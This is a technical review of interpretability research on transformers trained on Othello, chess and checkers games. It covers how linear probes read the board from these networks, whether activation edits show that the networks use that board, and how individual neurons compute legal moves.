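Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that, in hindsight, "mine" and "yours" suit the game better than colours do. Both players follow the same rules, so a network that encodes the board this way can apply them identically on every turn. If it encoded colours, it would need to apply them differently for Black and White.

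One of the baselines in this study looks wrong. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained network read only about 35% of squares correctly. A properly fitted probe should do at least as well as always guessing the most common contents of each square at that stage of the game, which gives 61.8%. The 73% that Li and colleagues found for an untrained network is a safer comparison, although they measured it with colour labels. Probe accuracy on the trained network is far above both figures.

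Later work has kept the new labels but used smaller probes. A separate linear probe for each square needs 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 weights. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that the square and its contents are distinct concepts. A probe can therefore learn one vector for each square and one for each kind of contents, and combine them, instead of learning every pairing separately. Cao and colleagues use a probe of this type with 56,582 weights.

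### Chess-GPT

Karvonen wanted to know whether a network could learn the board from human games, given enough of them. Earlier attempts to read the board linearly from the Othello network trained on human games had gone badly, and Karvonen suspected that its training set was too small. Many more human games are available for chess, and Karvonen trained Chess-GPT on 16 million from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello collection. One version had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million.

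The input is ordinary chess notation, such as 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, given one character at a time. There are 32 possible characters, and a game can be up to 1,023 characters long. The network even has to learn that "N", "f" and "3" together make up a move, while "2." is only a turn number. Unlike the notation Toshniwal and colleagues used, this one names the piece but usually not the square it came from.

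The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and the smaller one 99.6%. Karvonen also checked whether they were copying games from the training set. In a random sample of 100 games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, when each side had made ten moves. Copying therefore can't be how the network usually finds legal moves, though it might still happen occasionally, since a true rate as high as about 3% could produce no copies in a sample of 100.

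Like Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen read the board from the mover's point of view, training one set of 64 linear probes for White's turns and another for Black's. Within each set, a piece's colour determines whether it belongs to the mover, so the problem with the product m × t doesn't arise. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the 8-layer one, compared with about 75% for probes on untrained copies.

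Empty squares are easy to get right and could have inflated these scores, so the results for each type of piece are more informative. Karvonen reports them as F1 scores, which equal 1 when there are no missed pieces or false alarms. For the 16-layer network, every type of piece scored at least 0.98, so the probes weren't succeeding just by recognising empty squares. On the untrained copy, the scores for pieces ranged from 0.47 to 0.67, and empty squares scored 0.82.

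The probes were most accurate at layer 6 of the smaller network and layer 12 of the larger one. The larger network spread the work of computing the board over twice as many layers, and its board was slightly more accurate. Karvonen had thought it would be most efficient for a network to compute the board as early as possible and leave the remaining layers for choosing a move.

### From squares to whole boards

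An accuracy of 99.6% per square sounds close to perfect, but a chessboard has 64 squares and one mistake can change which moves are legal. If the errors were independent of each other, the share of boards with every square right would be

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77

so nearly a quarter of boards would contain a mistake. For the smaller network, at 99.1% per square, only about 56% of boards would be entirely right.

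The errors are probably not independent. A probe that puts a knight on the wrong square will often get two squares wrong, the one where the knight is and the one where the probe puts it. When errors cluster like this, they affect fewer boards, so more boards are entirely correct. At 99.6% accuracy per square, the average board has 0.004 × 64 ≈ 0.26 wrong squares, so at most 26% of boards can contain an error. The true share of perfect boards in Karvonen's test is therefore between 74% and 99.6%, and the estimate of 77% is close to the minimum.

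Karvonen reports accuracy per square but not for whole boards. The closest whole-board figures come from *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), which trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the position after every move. Those networks were given the correct positions during training, so they are not imitators. Walker and Lyons describe each position with 75 labels: the 64 squares, plus details such as whose turn it is, who may still castle, and the move counters. On new human games, a two-layer transformer got 99.45% of the labels right, but it got all 75 right in only 74.4% of positions. Independent errors would have given 66%, so the errors clustered somewhat. The network made no mistakes in only 11.9% of games.

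Their largest transformer had six layers and about 37 million parameters, between the two versions of Chess-GPT in size. It got 99.96% of positions entirely right. A transformer of this size can therefore track a chess game almost perfectly when trained directly to do so. If Chess-GPT's board is less accurate, its size is probably not the reason. Predicting human moves may not require a perfect board, or a linear probe may miss part of what the network encodes.

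In Othello, Nanda and colleagues checked whether their probes could read all 64 squares correctly at any layer of the random-game network. Positions in which no layer gave a fully correct board became more common towards the end of a game. They suggest that the network may be able to choose a legal move without working out the whole board, since most empty squares are legal moves by then, or that it may fail to keep track of so many flips and rely on simpler rules instead. Li and colleagues had found a related pattern with smaller nonlinear probes, which did worse on discs that had just appeared or flipped, and on those that hadn't changed for many moves, than on discs in between.

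### Too few games, or the wrong kind?

One of the two Othello-GPT networks represents the board less accurately than the other. It was trained on far fewer games, and those games came from people who were trying to win. Either difference could explain the lower accuracy.

The strategy may well be to blame. Strong players avoid terrible moves, so terrible moves are almost as rare in their games as illegal ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that a network trained to predict such games cannot tell the two apart. Random games, by contrast, contain legal moves of every quality. Toshniwal and colleagues' results fit this argument, since their networks were much better at naming one legal move than at listing them all. However, a good move depends on more of the board than a legal one does, so tracking the board should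 help a network more when it imitates people than when it predicts random games.

Chess-GPT shows that a network can learn the board from strategic play. More human games still might not have fixed the Othello network, because a chess move changes at most four squares, while an Othello move can flip discs along several lines at once.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language-model designs, from GPT-2 to much larger ones such as Mistral and LLaMA-2, on different numbers of human and random Othello games. The table shows how often the model's top move was illegal for three of the designs, all trained from random weights.

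| Training games | GPT-2 | T5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 human | 17.7% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| about 112,000 human | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| 20,000 random | 26.8% | 28.7% | 34.4% |
| 200,000 random | 13.6% | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| 2 million random | 10.4% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| about 24 million random | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

All seven designs made fewer illegal moves after training on 20,000 human games than after training on 20,000 random ones. They also did better with 112,000 human games than with 2 million random ones. The original network, which was trained on random games, therefore made almost no illegal moves because its training set was so large. Prior training on ordinary text often raised the error rate. For example, when GPT-2 was trained on all the human games, its error rate was 13.6% if it started from its language-trained weights and 5.6% if it started from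 scratch.

The comparison is uneven because the test games came from the same source as the training games. People tend to choose from a few sensible moves, so a network can often avoid an illegal move by predicting a popular one. In a random game, no legal move is more likely than another, so the network can't rely on this. A network could therefore have a lower error rate on human games even if it represents the board less accurately.

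Balogh and Jelasity partly avoided this problem in chess by testing every network against the same kind of opponent, one that chose legal moves at random. Each network played Black, and they counted the games in which it made an illegal move. With 500,000 training games, the network trained on human play made an illegal move in 82% of games, and the one trained on random play did so in 95%. With 16 million human games the figure was 11%, compared with 67% for 10 million random games. Training on human games therefore gave better results even though the opponent's moves were random.

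The order reversed when White played the legal move to which the network gave the highest probability. The network trained on 16 million human games then made an illegal move in 29% of games, and the one trained on 10 million random games did so in 17%. So neither kind of training game is better in every test, although larger training sets helped with both.

These comparisons all concern legal moves, but the original puzzle was also about how well a probe could read the board. Yuan and Søgaard took the activations of two networks for the same Othello games and looked for a matrix that would turn one set into the other, rather than training board probes. After this step, the similarity between pairs of networks ranged from about 69% to 97%. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than earlier probes had provided.

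That conclusion goes too far. Two networks could resemble each other because both encode which squares have been played, even if neither encodes who owns the discs. The reported similarities are all between trained networks, so there is no baseline to show how much of the resemblance comes from training. Each network in this comparison had also learned from only 20,000 games. With that much data, the designs trained on random games chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so a high similarity doesn't require an accurate representation of the board.

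Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, trained 8-layer networks on 22,607 human games of checkers and on 16 million random ones, again one character at a time, and probed both kinds of network. Checkers uses only 32 of the 64 squares, and the probes classified each of these as mine, yours or empty. The best probe read 86.6% of squares correctly in the human-game network and 87.2% in the random-game network, compared with about 76% in an untrained one. The probe was almost as accurate on the human-game network even though that network trained on about 700 times fewer games.

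This looks like evidence that human play is no obstacle, but the other results are odd. Nearly all the games that the human-game network generated were fully legal, even though the probes misread about four of the 32 squares in a typical position. The random-game network produced very few legal moves, even though probes read its board just as accurately. A probe's accuracy is evidently not a reliable guide to how well a network follows the rules.

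Memorisation may explain part of this. Joshi and colleagues trained for 600,000 steps with 100 sequences per step. If each sequence was one game, the network trained on human games went through each game about 2,600 times, compared with about four times for Chess-GPT with the same settings. A network with 25 million parameters could well have memorised many of the 22,607 games, and Joshi and colleagues don't report checking whether the games it generated were copies.

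The evidence on legal moves suggests that the human-game Othello network makes errors mainly because its training set was small. We don't yet know whether this also explains why its board is harder to read, because the networks that researchers have probed were trained on very different amounts of data. Yuan and Søgaard trained some of their Othello networks on equal numbers of human and random games. Training "mine" and "yours" probes on those networks could show whether human play makes the board harder to read.

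## Does the model use the board it encodes?

A network could compute an accurate board and still choose its moves some other way. Researchers test this by intervening on the network's activations. Suppose the moves so far in an Othello game have left a white disc on E6. The researcher changes only the activations until a probe reads a black disc there, then lets the network finish its computation. If the network now gives high probability to the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6, its choice depends on the encoded board. If it still gives high probability to the old moves, the probe has found information that the network isn't using, at least at that point.

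The result needs a baseline because many moves are legal on both the original and edited boards, so even an unedited network scores fairly well on the edited one. A large enough change in any direction might also alter the network's choice of move, so a careful test includes random changes of the same size.

### Editing Othello-GPT

To edit the board with their nonlinear probes, Li and colleagues used gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network, but applied it to the activations and kept the probe's weights fixed:

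x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the residual stream vector for the latest move, L is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of each step.

An edit at one layer tends not to last, because the next layer's attention heads also read the unedited vectors for earlier moves, which still reflect the true board. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 and the following layer flipped it back. They therefore repeated the edit after every layer up to the last, and the later edits held. Starting at layer 4 worked best. Starting much earlier disturbed layers that did not yet encode the board reliably. Editing only the deepest layers changed the probe's reading but left too few layers for the network to work out new moves.

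The experiment used 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. If the edited board had N legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the network's N highest-ranked moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Editing the encoded board cut the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 in the reachable positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in the unreachable ones. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one and counts as two errors, so 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in 17 positions. The network can't have memorised moves for the unreachable positions, because no training game could contain them.

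Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with simple addition, using their "mine", "yours" and "empty" directions. Flipping a disc this way cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one cut them from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found that in the second half of a game the network often ranks all the legal moves highest at an earlier layer than the one where a probe first reads the whole board correctly, so it may be choosing moves without the board. However, editing the board in such late positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves, or starts with simple rules and uses the board to refine the result.

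These error counts come from the network trained on random games. For the network trained on championship games, Li and colleagues show only example maps of how much editing each square changes the probability of the top-ranked move. In the random-game network, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it also used the board to find good moves. But Karvonen notes that the linear methods had earlier given poor results on an Othello network trained on human games. The better evidence about networks that imitate people comes from chess.

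### Removing a pawn from Chess-GPT

Karvonen edited Chess-GPT, which learned from human games, as follows:

1. Give the network a game and let it choose a move. Suppose it moves White's pawn from c2 to c3.
2. Delete the c2 pawn from a copy of the board and list the moves that are legal without it.
3. Take the 512 weights that the c2 probe uses to recognise "my pawn", and subtract a multiple of them from the residual stream at several layers. The text of the game stays the same, and still implies a pawn on c2.
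4. Sample five new moves from the edited network and check them against both boards.

Karvonen did this in 5,000 positions. (The same kind of vector addition can change how strongly the network plays.)

| Network | Legal on the true board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
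| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without an edit, about 41% of moves are legal on the altered board, mostly because the network keeps moving the deleted piece. The edit raises that share to over 90%.

Subtracting the vector seems to make the network treat c2 as empty, not just lower the probability of c3. If the edit only blocked that one move, nearly all the remaining moves would still be legal on the true board. In the larger network, the share that was legal there fell to 85.4%, while 92.0% were legal with the piece removed, so at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only with the piece gone. Karvonen's example is a queen moving from d3 to c2, which is impossible while its own pawn stands there. The unedited network almost never makes such a move.

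The edit also affected the probes' output for other squares. In Karvonen's maps of that output, the c2 pawn disappears, but the other pawns become less distinct. The probe for another square multiplies the same activations by its own weights w, so subtracting α times the vector p changes its score by −α(w · p). That change is zero only if w and p are at right angles. Karvonen's probes have 64 × 13 = 832 directions, which cannot all be at right angles to one another because the activations have only 512 dimensions.

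Othello needs only 192 directions (64 squares × 3 states), but they can still overlap. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a student report by Baldwin, studies a network trained on random games. Baldwin flipped the disc on A1 in the network's encoded board, but the disc on B2 flipped too. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the board Baldwin had intended. Its output matched the board with both discs flipped, so even this failed edit is some evidence that the network uses what the probe reads.

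Edits also have to be the right strength. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths in each position, at least one produced legal moves about 98% of the time. That is an upper limit, because it relies on choosing the strength after seeing the moves. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, removed pieces from another chess network's internal board and succeeded 92% of the time with a well-chosen strength. Edits outside a narrow range of strengths failed, and the best strength was higher at the very start of a game than later.

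### Probes against sparse autoencoders

A stronger reply to the sceptic is an edit that leaves the moving piece alone. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, give one, using a 12-layer network trained on 94 million Lichess games. After 1.e4 d5, the network gave a probability of 75.8% to capturing Black's d5 pawn with White's e4 pawn. They then edited Black's pawns to match the position after 1.e4 e5, by computing

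u = (pawn on d7) + (pawn on e5) − (pawn on d5) − (pawn on e7)

from the probes' black-pawn vectors and adding a multiple of u to the activations. White's e4 pawn has no legal move in that position. After the edit, its probability fell to almost nothing and the d2 pawn received 76%. The edit didn't include the vector for White's e4 pawn, so it can't have worked by erasing that pawn.

Davis and colleagues also compared vectors from linear probes with vectors from sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder is meant to split activations into separate concepts, so its vectors might cause fewer side effects. For some of the autoencoder vectors, they trained a probe on the autoencoder's features and converted its weights back into a residual stream vector. For the others, they took the difference between the average features with and without a given piece. In each test they removed the piece that the network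 was about to move, and measured how much probability the network gave to moves that were legal without it.

The unedited network scored 41.0%, the autoencoder edits about 41%, and the probe edits 88.8%, so the autoencoder edits did almost nothing. Davis and colleagues call the two edit scores success rates of 88% and 41%, which makes the autoencoders look about half as good as the probes.

The direction of the probe edits mattered, not only their size. The network's top choice stayed the same after only 0.05% of probe edits, but after 98.75% of edits that added a random vector of the same length.

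The autoencoders had lost some of the board. Probes trained on their features did no better than a linear probe at layer 3 of the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a smaller gap for Karvonen and colleagues' chess autoencoders, which scored 0.85 on reconstructing the board, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. Davis and colleagues think the main problem is that an autoencoder learns whatever features best rebuild the activations, and these may combine unrelated pieces and squares. They tested only one autoencoder design at one edit strength, so other designs or strengths might work better. Probe edits worked on the same network, so the failure isn't evidence that the network ignores its board.

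### Tests that point the other way

Balogh and Jelasity reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that in most of their chess networks the boards their probes read have no causal effect on the predictions. One of those networks learned from the same collection of 16 million Lichess games as Chess-GPT. They relied on tests other than editing activations.

In these networks, the probe and the part that predicts the move both read the final layer's vector. Balogh and Jelasity computed the gradient of each one's loss with respect to that vector, which is the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. If both relied on the same information, the two gradients should tend to point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, was 0.034 for the Lichess network and lower for all the others. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the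 two tasks use independent parts of the vector.

They also built an opponent that always played the legal move that made the probe's board least accurate. If the network relied on that board, this opponent should have caused many errors. It caused the Lichess network to make an error in only about 6% of games, compared with 11% for an opponent that played at random and 39% for one that directly sought out illegal replies. These figures include games in which the network wrongly predicted that play was over. Such predictions accounted for more than half of its errors against the random opponent.

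When the probe-misleading opponent did provoke an illegal move, Balogh and Jelasity checked whether the move would have been legal on the probe's board. For the Lichess network this was true of only 19% of the illegal moves. The network made the other 81% even though the probe's board ruled them out. (The paper's running text describes this ratio the other way round, but only the table's caption fits the argument.)

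Finally, they trained some networks to output the board as well as the next move. For the Lichess games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0% of squares to almost 100%. The share of legal moves in ordinary test games hardly changed, going from 99.85% to 99.83%, and the gradients were even closer to perpendicular.

### Do the findings conflict?

These findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the researchers looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the final layer, where the network has almost finished choosing its move. A network must combine facts about both squares to work out whether a queen can go from d3 to c2, but the last step before the output mostly adds up weighted activations. A board still readable in the final layer may be left over from earlier layers that have already used it.

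Karvonen edited the 8-layer Chess-GPT at one layer at a time, which shows where the board matters:

| Layer edited | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7.7% |
| Layer 2 | 23.0% |
| Layer 3 | 47.6% |
| Layer 4 | 73.4% |
| Layer 5 | 85.5% |
| Layer 6 | 77.2% |
| Layer 7 | 56.8% |
| Layer 8 | 42.5% |

An edit at layer 5 alone works nearly as well as one spread over several layers. An edit at the last layer barely changes the score from the 41.0% the network gets with no edit, so Karvonen's result for that layer agrees with Balogh and Jelasity's. The very low scores at layers 1 and 2 probably mean that a strong edit there disrupts the network before it has computed the board.

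Other networks show the same pattern. In the preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), edits worked best between layers 3 and 7 of 12, although the probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8. The preprint's explanation is that an early edit comes before the network has encoded the board, and a late one comes after the network has used it. Baldwin overwrote the whole residual stream vector for the latest move with one calculated from the board of a different Othello game. This worked best at layers 4 and 5, whereas the probe was most accurate at layer 6. The network therefore doesn't necessarily use the board at the layer where a probe reads it best.

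The probes' labels also differed, but this probably matters less. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as white or black and used the same probe for both players' turns. This approach had failed in Othello, but in chess the probes classified 97.0% of squares correctly. The gradients were nearly at right angles even for the jointly trained probes, which made almost no errors. Davis and colleagues also used white and black labels in their successful edits, but they used separate probes for White's and Black's turns, so a piece's colour always showed whether it belonged to the player to move.

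The gradient test might also miss a real connection. The probe's loss depends on all 64 squares, most of which have no bearing on the next move. The network's loss depends on which of many legal moves the player chose, and a more accurate board wouldn't necessarily make that move more likely. The gradients could therefore be almost at right angles even in a layer where the network uses the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) gives another reason for caution about angles. In its networks, which were trained on more than one version of Othello's rules, probe vectors from one version could edit boards in another almost as well as that version's own vectors, even when the two sets were only moderately similar.

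In most cases where the network made an illegal move, its final layer held enough information to rule that move out. The encoded board may have been wrong in the middle layers and corrected too late to affect the move. Or the network may have several ways of choosing moves, only some of which use the board, as Nanda and colleagues suggest for late positions in Othello. Edits to the encoded board can't exclude this, because they show only that the board can affect the moves, not that the network always relies on it.

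*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out a weakness in the usual edits. They change only the latest token's vector, often at several layers, while the earlier tokens keep supplying information about the true board. A cleaner edit would change every token's vector at a single layer, so that everything computed afterwards depended only on edited activations.

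On current evidence, chess networks use the board they encode, mostly in their middle layers, but they don't follow it on every move. Tests of the final layer can't establish Balogh and Jelasity's broader conclusion that the board has no causal role.

### An experiment that would decide

The most direct test would be to edit the board in Balogh and Jelasity's networks, which they have released. The edits would probably work, because those networks have almost the same design as the one Davis and colleagues edited, with 12 layers, 768 activations per token and a separate token for each square. If the edits failed at every layer, the conflict would be real, and researchers would have to look for its cause in how the networks were trained.

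The experiment would need separate probes for White's and Black's turns at each layer. A researcher would remove a piece at one layer at a time and compare the model's moves with those it makes without an edit and with a random vector of equal length. The researcher would then repeat the gradient and misleading-opponent tests at the layer where edits worked best. If the gradients were still at right angles there, the gradient test could not detect that a network uses its board.

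The network's own mistakes would be even more informative. Suppose it moves a bishop through a square occupied by a pawn. If the board encoded in the middle layers lacks that pawn, a researcher could edit the encoding to add it. If the illegal move then disappears, the mistake came from the faulty encoding. If the encoded board already included the pawn, the network either did not use that board or misapplied the rules to it. Repeating this over many illegal moves would show how often the network makes a mistake despite encoding the board accurately.

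## How does the network compute the board, and why does it track squares it does not need yet?

An ordinary program follows a game by keeping one copy of the board and updating it after every move. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, point out that a transformer can't work this way, because it can take only as many steps in a row as it has layers. Attention in one layer reads what the layers below it computed for earlier moves. Suppose the board after move 20 is complete at the fifth layer. When the network processes move 21, it can't read that board and update it until the sixth layer. Moves 22 and 23 would need the seventh and eighth layers, and an eight-layer network would have no layer left for move 24.

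The network therefore has to work out each board from the whole list of moves in a few steps, using partial results from earlier moves.

### What a chess move has to change

In chess, part of computing the board is easy, because a move such as Nf3 names the piece that now stands on f3. But the network also has to mark the knight's old square as empty, and it can find that square only from earlier moves.

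Earlier studies found linear encodings of the board in game-playing networks but did not explain how the networks compute them. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei proposes an algorithm to explain how a GPT-2-style transformer trained on chess transcripts does this. The abstract describes the training games only as PGN, the standard format for recording chess games, so they could be random games rather than human ones.

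Karvonen and colleagues found very little information about the board in the first layer of Chess-GPT, which learned from human games. A sparse autoencoder trained on that layer's output scored only 0.01 out of 1 on reconstructing the position. Karvonen's probes were most accurate at the sixth of eight layers, so the network must do most of the computation in between. The board is easier to read at some characters than at others. There is no definite board to compare with halfway through a move, such as after the "f" in "Nf3", so Karvonen and colleagues measured it only at the full stops that follow the turn numbers.

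### A bag of heuristics

Lin and colleagues traced how the Othello-GPT trained on random games computes the board, down to single neurons. A neuron is one unit of an MLP. It becomes active when its inputs match a learned pattern, and then adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. Their best guess is that the network combines many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and may be wrong, rather than using a general procedure for updating the board.

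The simplest thing to compute is which squares are occupied. In the 50 games Lin and colleagues examined, one first-layer attention head brought in the square played one move earlier, and another brought in the square played two moves earlier. They suspect the other heads in that layer cover the rest of the game, but did not check.

Working out who owns each disc is harder. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that some attention heads follow one player's moves and others follow the opponent's, even in a single-layer network. These heads could supply a first guess that each disc belongs to whoever placed it, but the guess is wrong once that disc flips.

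One of the neurons that deal with flips is in the second layer. Its rule is:

*If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

The rule amounts to a guess that the new disc on A4 has trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. It is now the opponent's turn, so all these discs are "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. The rule doesn't need to check that D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four central squares that hold a disc from the start. A neuron in the first layer suppresses this neuron if nobody has played on B4.

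The rule checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not who owns the discs there, so it is sometimes wrong. If the player who moved to A4 already owned B4, the move traps nothing in that row. An opposing disc on C4 then stays as it was, but the neuron still shifts C4 towards "yours". Later layers correct the mistake, but the network takes longer to reach the right answer. This fits a finding by Lin and colleagues, who applied a probe after every layer and saw that the encoded contents of a square often changed back and forth during the first five layers before settling.

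The rule also works in only one place on the board. The same arrangement of discs one row down does not activate the neuron, so the network must handle it another way.

### From the board to the legal moves

Later layers contain neurons that recognise when a particular move is legal. A move is legal if it fits at least one of 1,036 patterns, each a combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs. Lin and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity showed almost perfectly (with an F1 score above 0.99) whether any of a group of patterns for one move was on the board. Such neurons in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered 75.2% of the patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when they lowered the threshold to 0.9 and included neurons that respond to more than one move.

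Removing one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, removing a neuron instead raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last-layer neurons even out the probabilities, because in random games every legal move is equally likely. Human players don't choose all legal moves equally often, so this part of the mechanism probably doesn't carry over to networks trained on human games.

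Some other neurons respond mainly to the move number, regardless of which moves were played. This is a useful shortcut for predicting legal moves, because edge and corner moves are rarely legal early in the game but often legal later. It should also help a network imitate people, who play differently in the opening than in the endgame.

Lin and colleagues can't rule out that the network has a general procedure as well as the separate rules. But a general procedure might not be any simpler. In the discussion under the post, one reader pointed out that even a rule that worked anywhere on the board would have to run separately for every square within a single pass through the network. Storing a separate version for each square might be no less efficient, and a reply called it plausible that Othello-GPT is already close to the best its architecture allows. The limit on consecutive steps applies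 to any transformer of this type, so networks trained on human games probably rely on partial, correctable guesses too.

### Extracting the rules automatically

Finding these rules by hand is slow. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, again using the network trained on random games. For each neuron, they used 6,000 games to fit a decision tree, which predicts a value through a series of yes-or-no questions. The questions covered the contents of each square, the latest move, and which discs that move flipped. Each tree was limited to four questions in a row.

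A path through the tree that ends in high activity can be read as a rule. For example, a neuron might be active when C1 is empty, D2 holds an opposing disc and E3 holds one of the player's own, which means it detects that a move to C1 is legal along that diagonal. (The paper numbers the rows from 0, so it calls these squares C0, D1 and E2.) Most neurons have several such paths, and any one of them is enough to activate the neuron.

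In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. This may be an underestimate because each path through a tree was limited to four questions. A line with three trapped discs involves five squares (the empty one, the three discs and the player's own disc at the end), so one path can't check them all.

When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those neurons instead sharply reduced accuracy, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

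A narrower experiment tested whether the neurons do what their rules describe. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They removed the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did.

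| Effect of removing the neurons | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Average fall, 48 squares outside the central 4×4 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Move drops below 1% of its original probability, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| Move drops below 1%, 48 outer squares | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

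The neurons affect the moves their rules predict, but how specific the effect looks depends on the measure. Singh and colleagues describe it as roughly five to ten times stronger for the matching pattern, but it is only about twice as strong when measured by the average fall in probability. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the matching cases, so the network must have other ways of recognising a legal move.

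Some of the unexplained neurons may not follow local rules. Singh and colleagues cite work by Maar, who found circuits in Othello-GPT that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. Decision trees fitted to one neuron at a time would miss a mechanism like that. The bag of heuristics describes much of the network well, particularly the part that turns the board into legal moves, but it leaves more than half of the sixth layer unexplained.

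Nobody has yet reported a comparable count for a network trained on human games. Different patterns would be common in human games, and the rules for those patterns would get more training. Some neurons would presumably also respond to what makes a move attractive to a player, which doesn't help predict moves in random games.

### Why training rewards squares that don't matter yet

Many discs have no effect on which moves are legal next. A network that only had to predict the next move in a random game could ignore them, yet probes can read them from the network too. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains this by how training shapes the network, rather than by what the finished network does with the information.

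Suppose the disc on G7 does not affect the legal moves after move 20 but will affect them after move 30. Training can still lead the network to encode the owner of G7 at move 20, and one way is through later predictions. When the network predicts the move after move 30, its attention heads can read the vectors it computed for earlier moves. If the vector for move 20 already contains useful information about G7, the later prediction improves, so training strengthens the computation that put it there. Rofin and colleagues call this pre-caching, a term from earlier work on language models.

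The other way is circuit sharing, which arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every move. In some other game, G7 matters at move 20, or at move 12, so training adjusts the weights to compute who owns it. The same weights then compute this even in games where it makes no difference.

Rofin and colleagues turned this into an exact division of the training signal. They pick a move i and a layer, and call the residual stream vector at that point r. The gradient of the total loss, which determines how training changes the weights, is then a sum of three parts:

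∇L = direct + pre-cached + shared

To calculate the parts, they work out the gradient for each prediction twice. The first version, ∇Lⱼ, is the ordinary gradient for the prediction made after move j. The second, ∇Lⱼ*, treats r as a constant, so it leaves out any influence that passes through r. Then

direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

pre-cached = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*), summed over every j except i

shared = Σ ∇Lⱼ*, summed over every j

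The direct part of the gradient pushes r to help with the next move, the pre-cached part pushes it to help with later moves, and the shared part comes from everything that doesn't go through r. The three parts add up to the ordinary gradient because the starred terms cancel.

Rofin and colleagues first tested the idea on small artificial tasks. In one, a sequence began with ten random tokens, and the most frequent of them determined the next ten. A running count doesn't help the network predict the random tokens, but the network needs it afterwards. They blocked pre-caching by cutting the gradient between positions, and blocked circuit sharing by using separate weights for the two halves. With both blocked, probes recovered the count least reliably during the first half. Allowing either one made the probes more reliable. In a harder task that needed two attention steps in sequence, networks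 without pre-caching failed to learn the task.

### Useful and useless squares in Othello

The Othello experiment used a six-layer network trained on about 5 million random games. An occupied square counted as useful in a given position if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. Linear probes read useful squares more accurately than useless ones at every layer, and the gap widened in layers closer to the output.

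To find out where each encoding came from, Rofin and colleagues trained the network twice in exactly the same way. After the first run they fitted the probes. During the second run they measured, at each step, how far the network still was from its final encoding:

R = ½ (w · r_now − w · r_final)²

w is the probe's direction for a square, and the two r vectors come from the partly trained network and the finished one. They then calculated how much each part of the gradient reduced R and summed this over the whole run. The table gives 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means that part of the gradient moved the encoding towards its final form.

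| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

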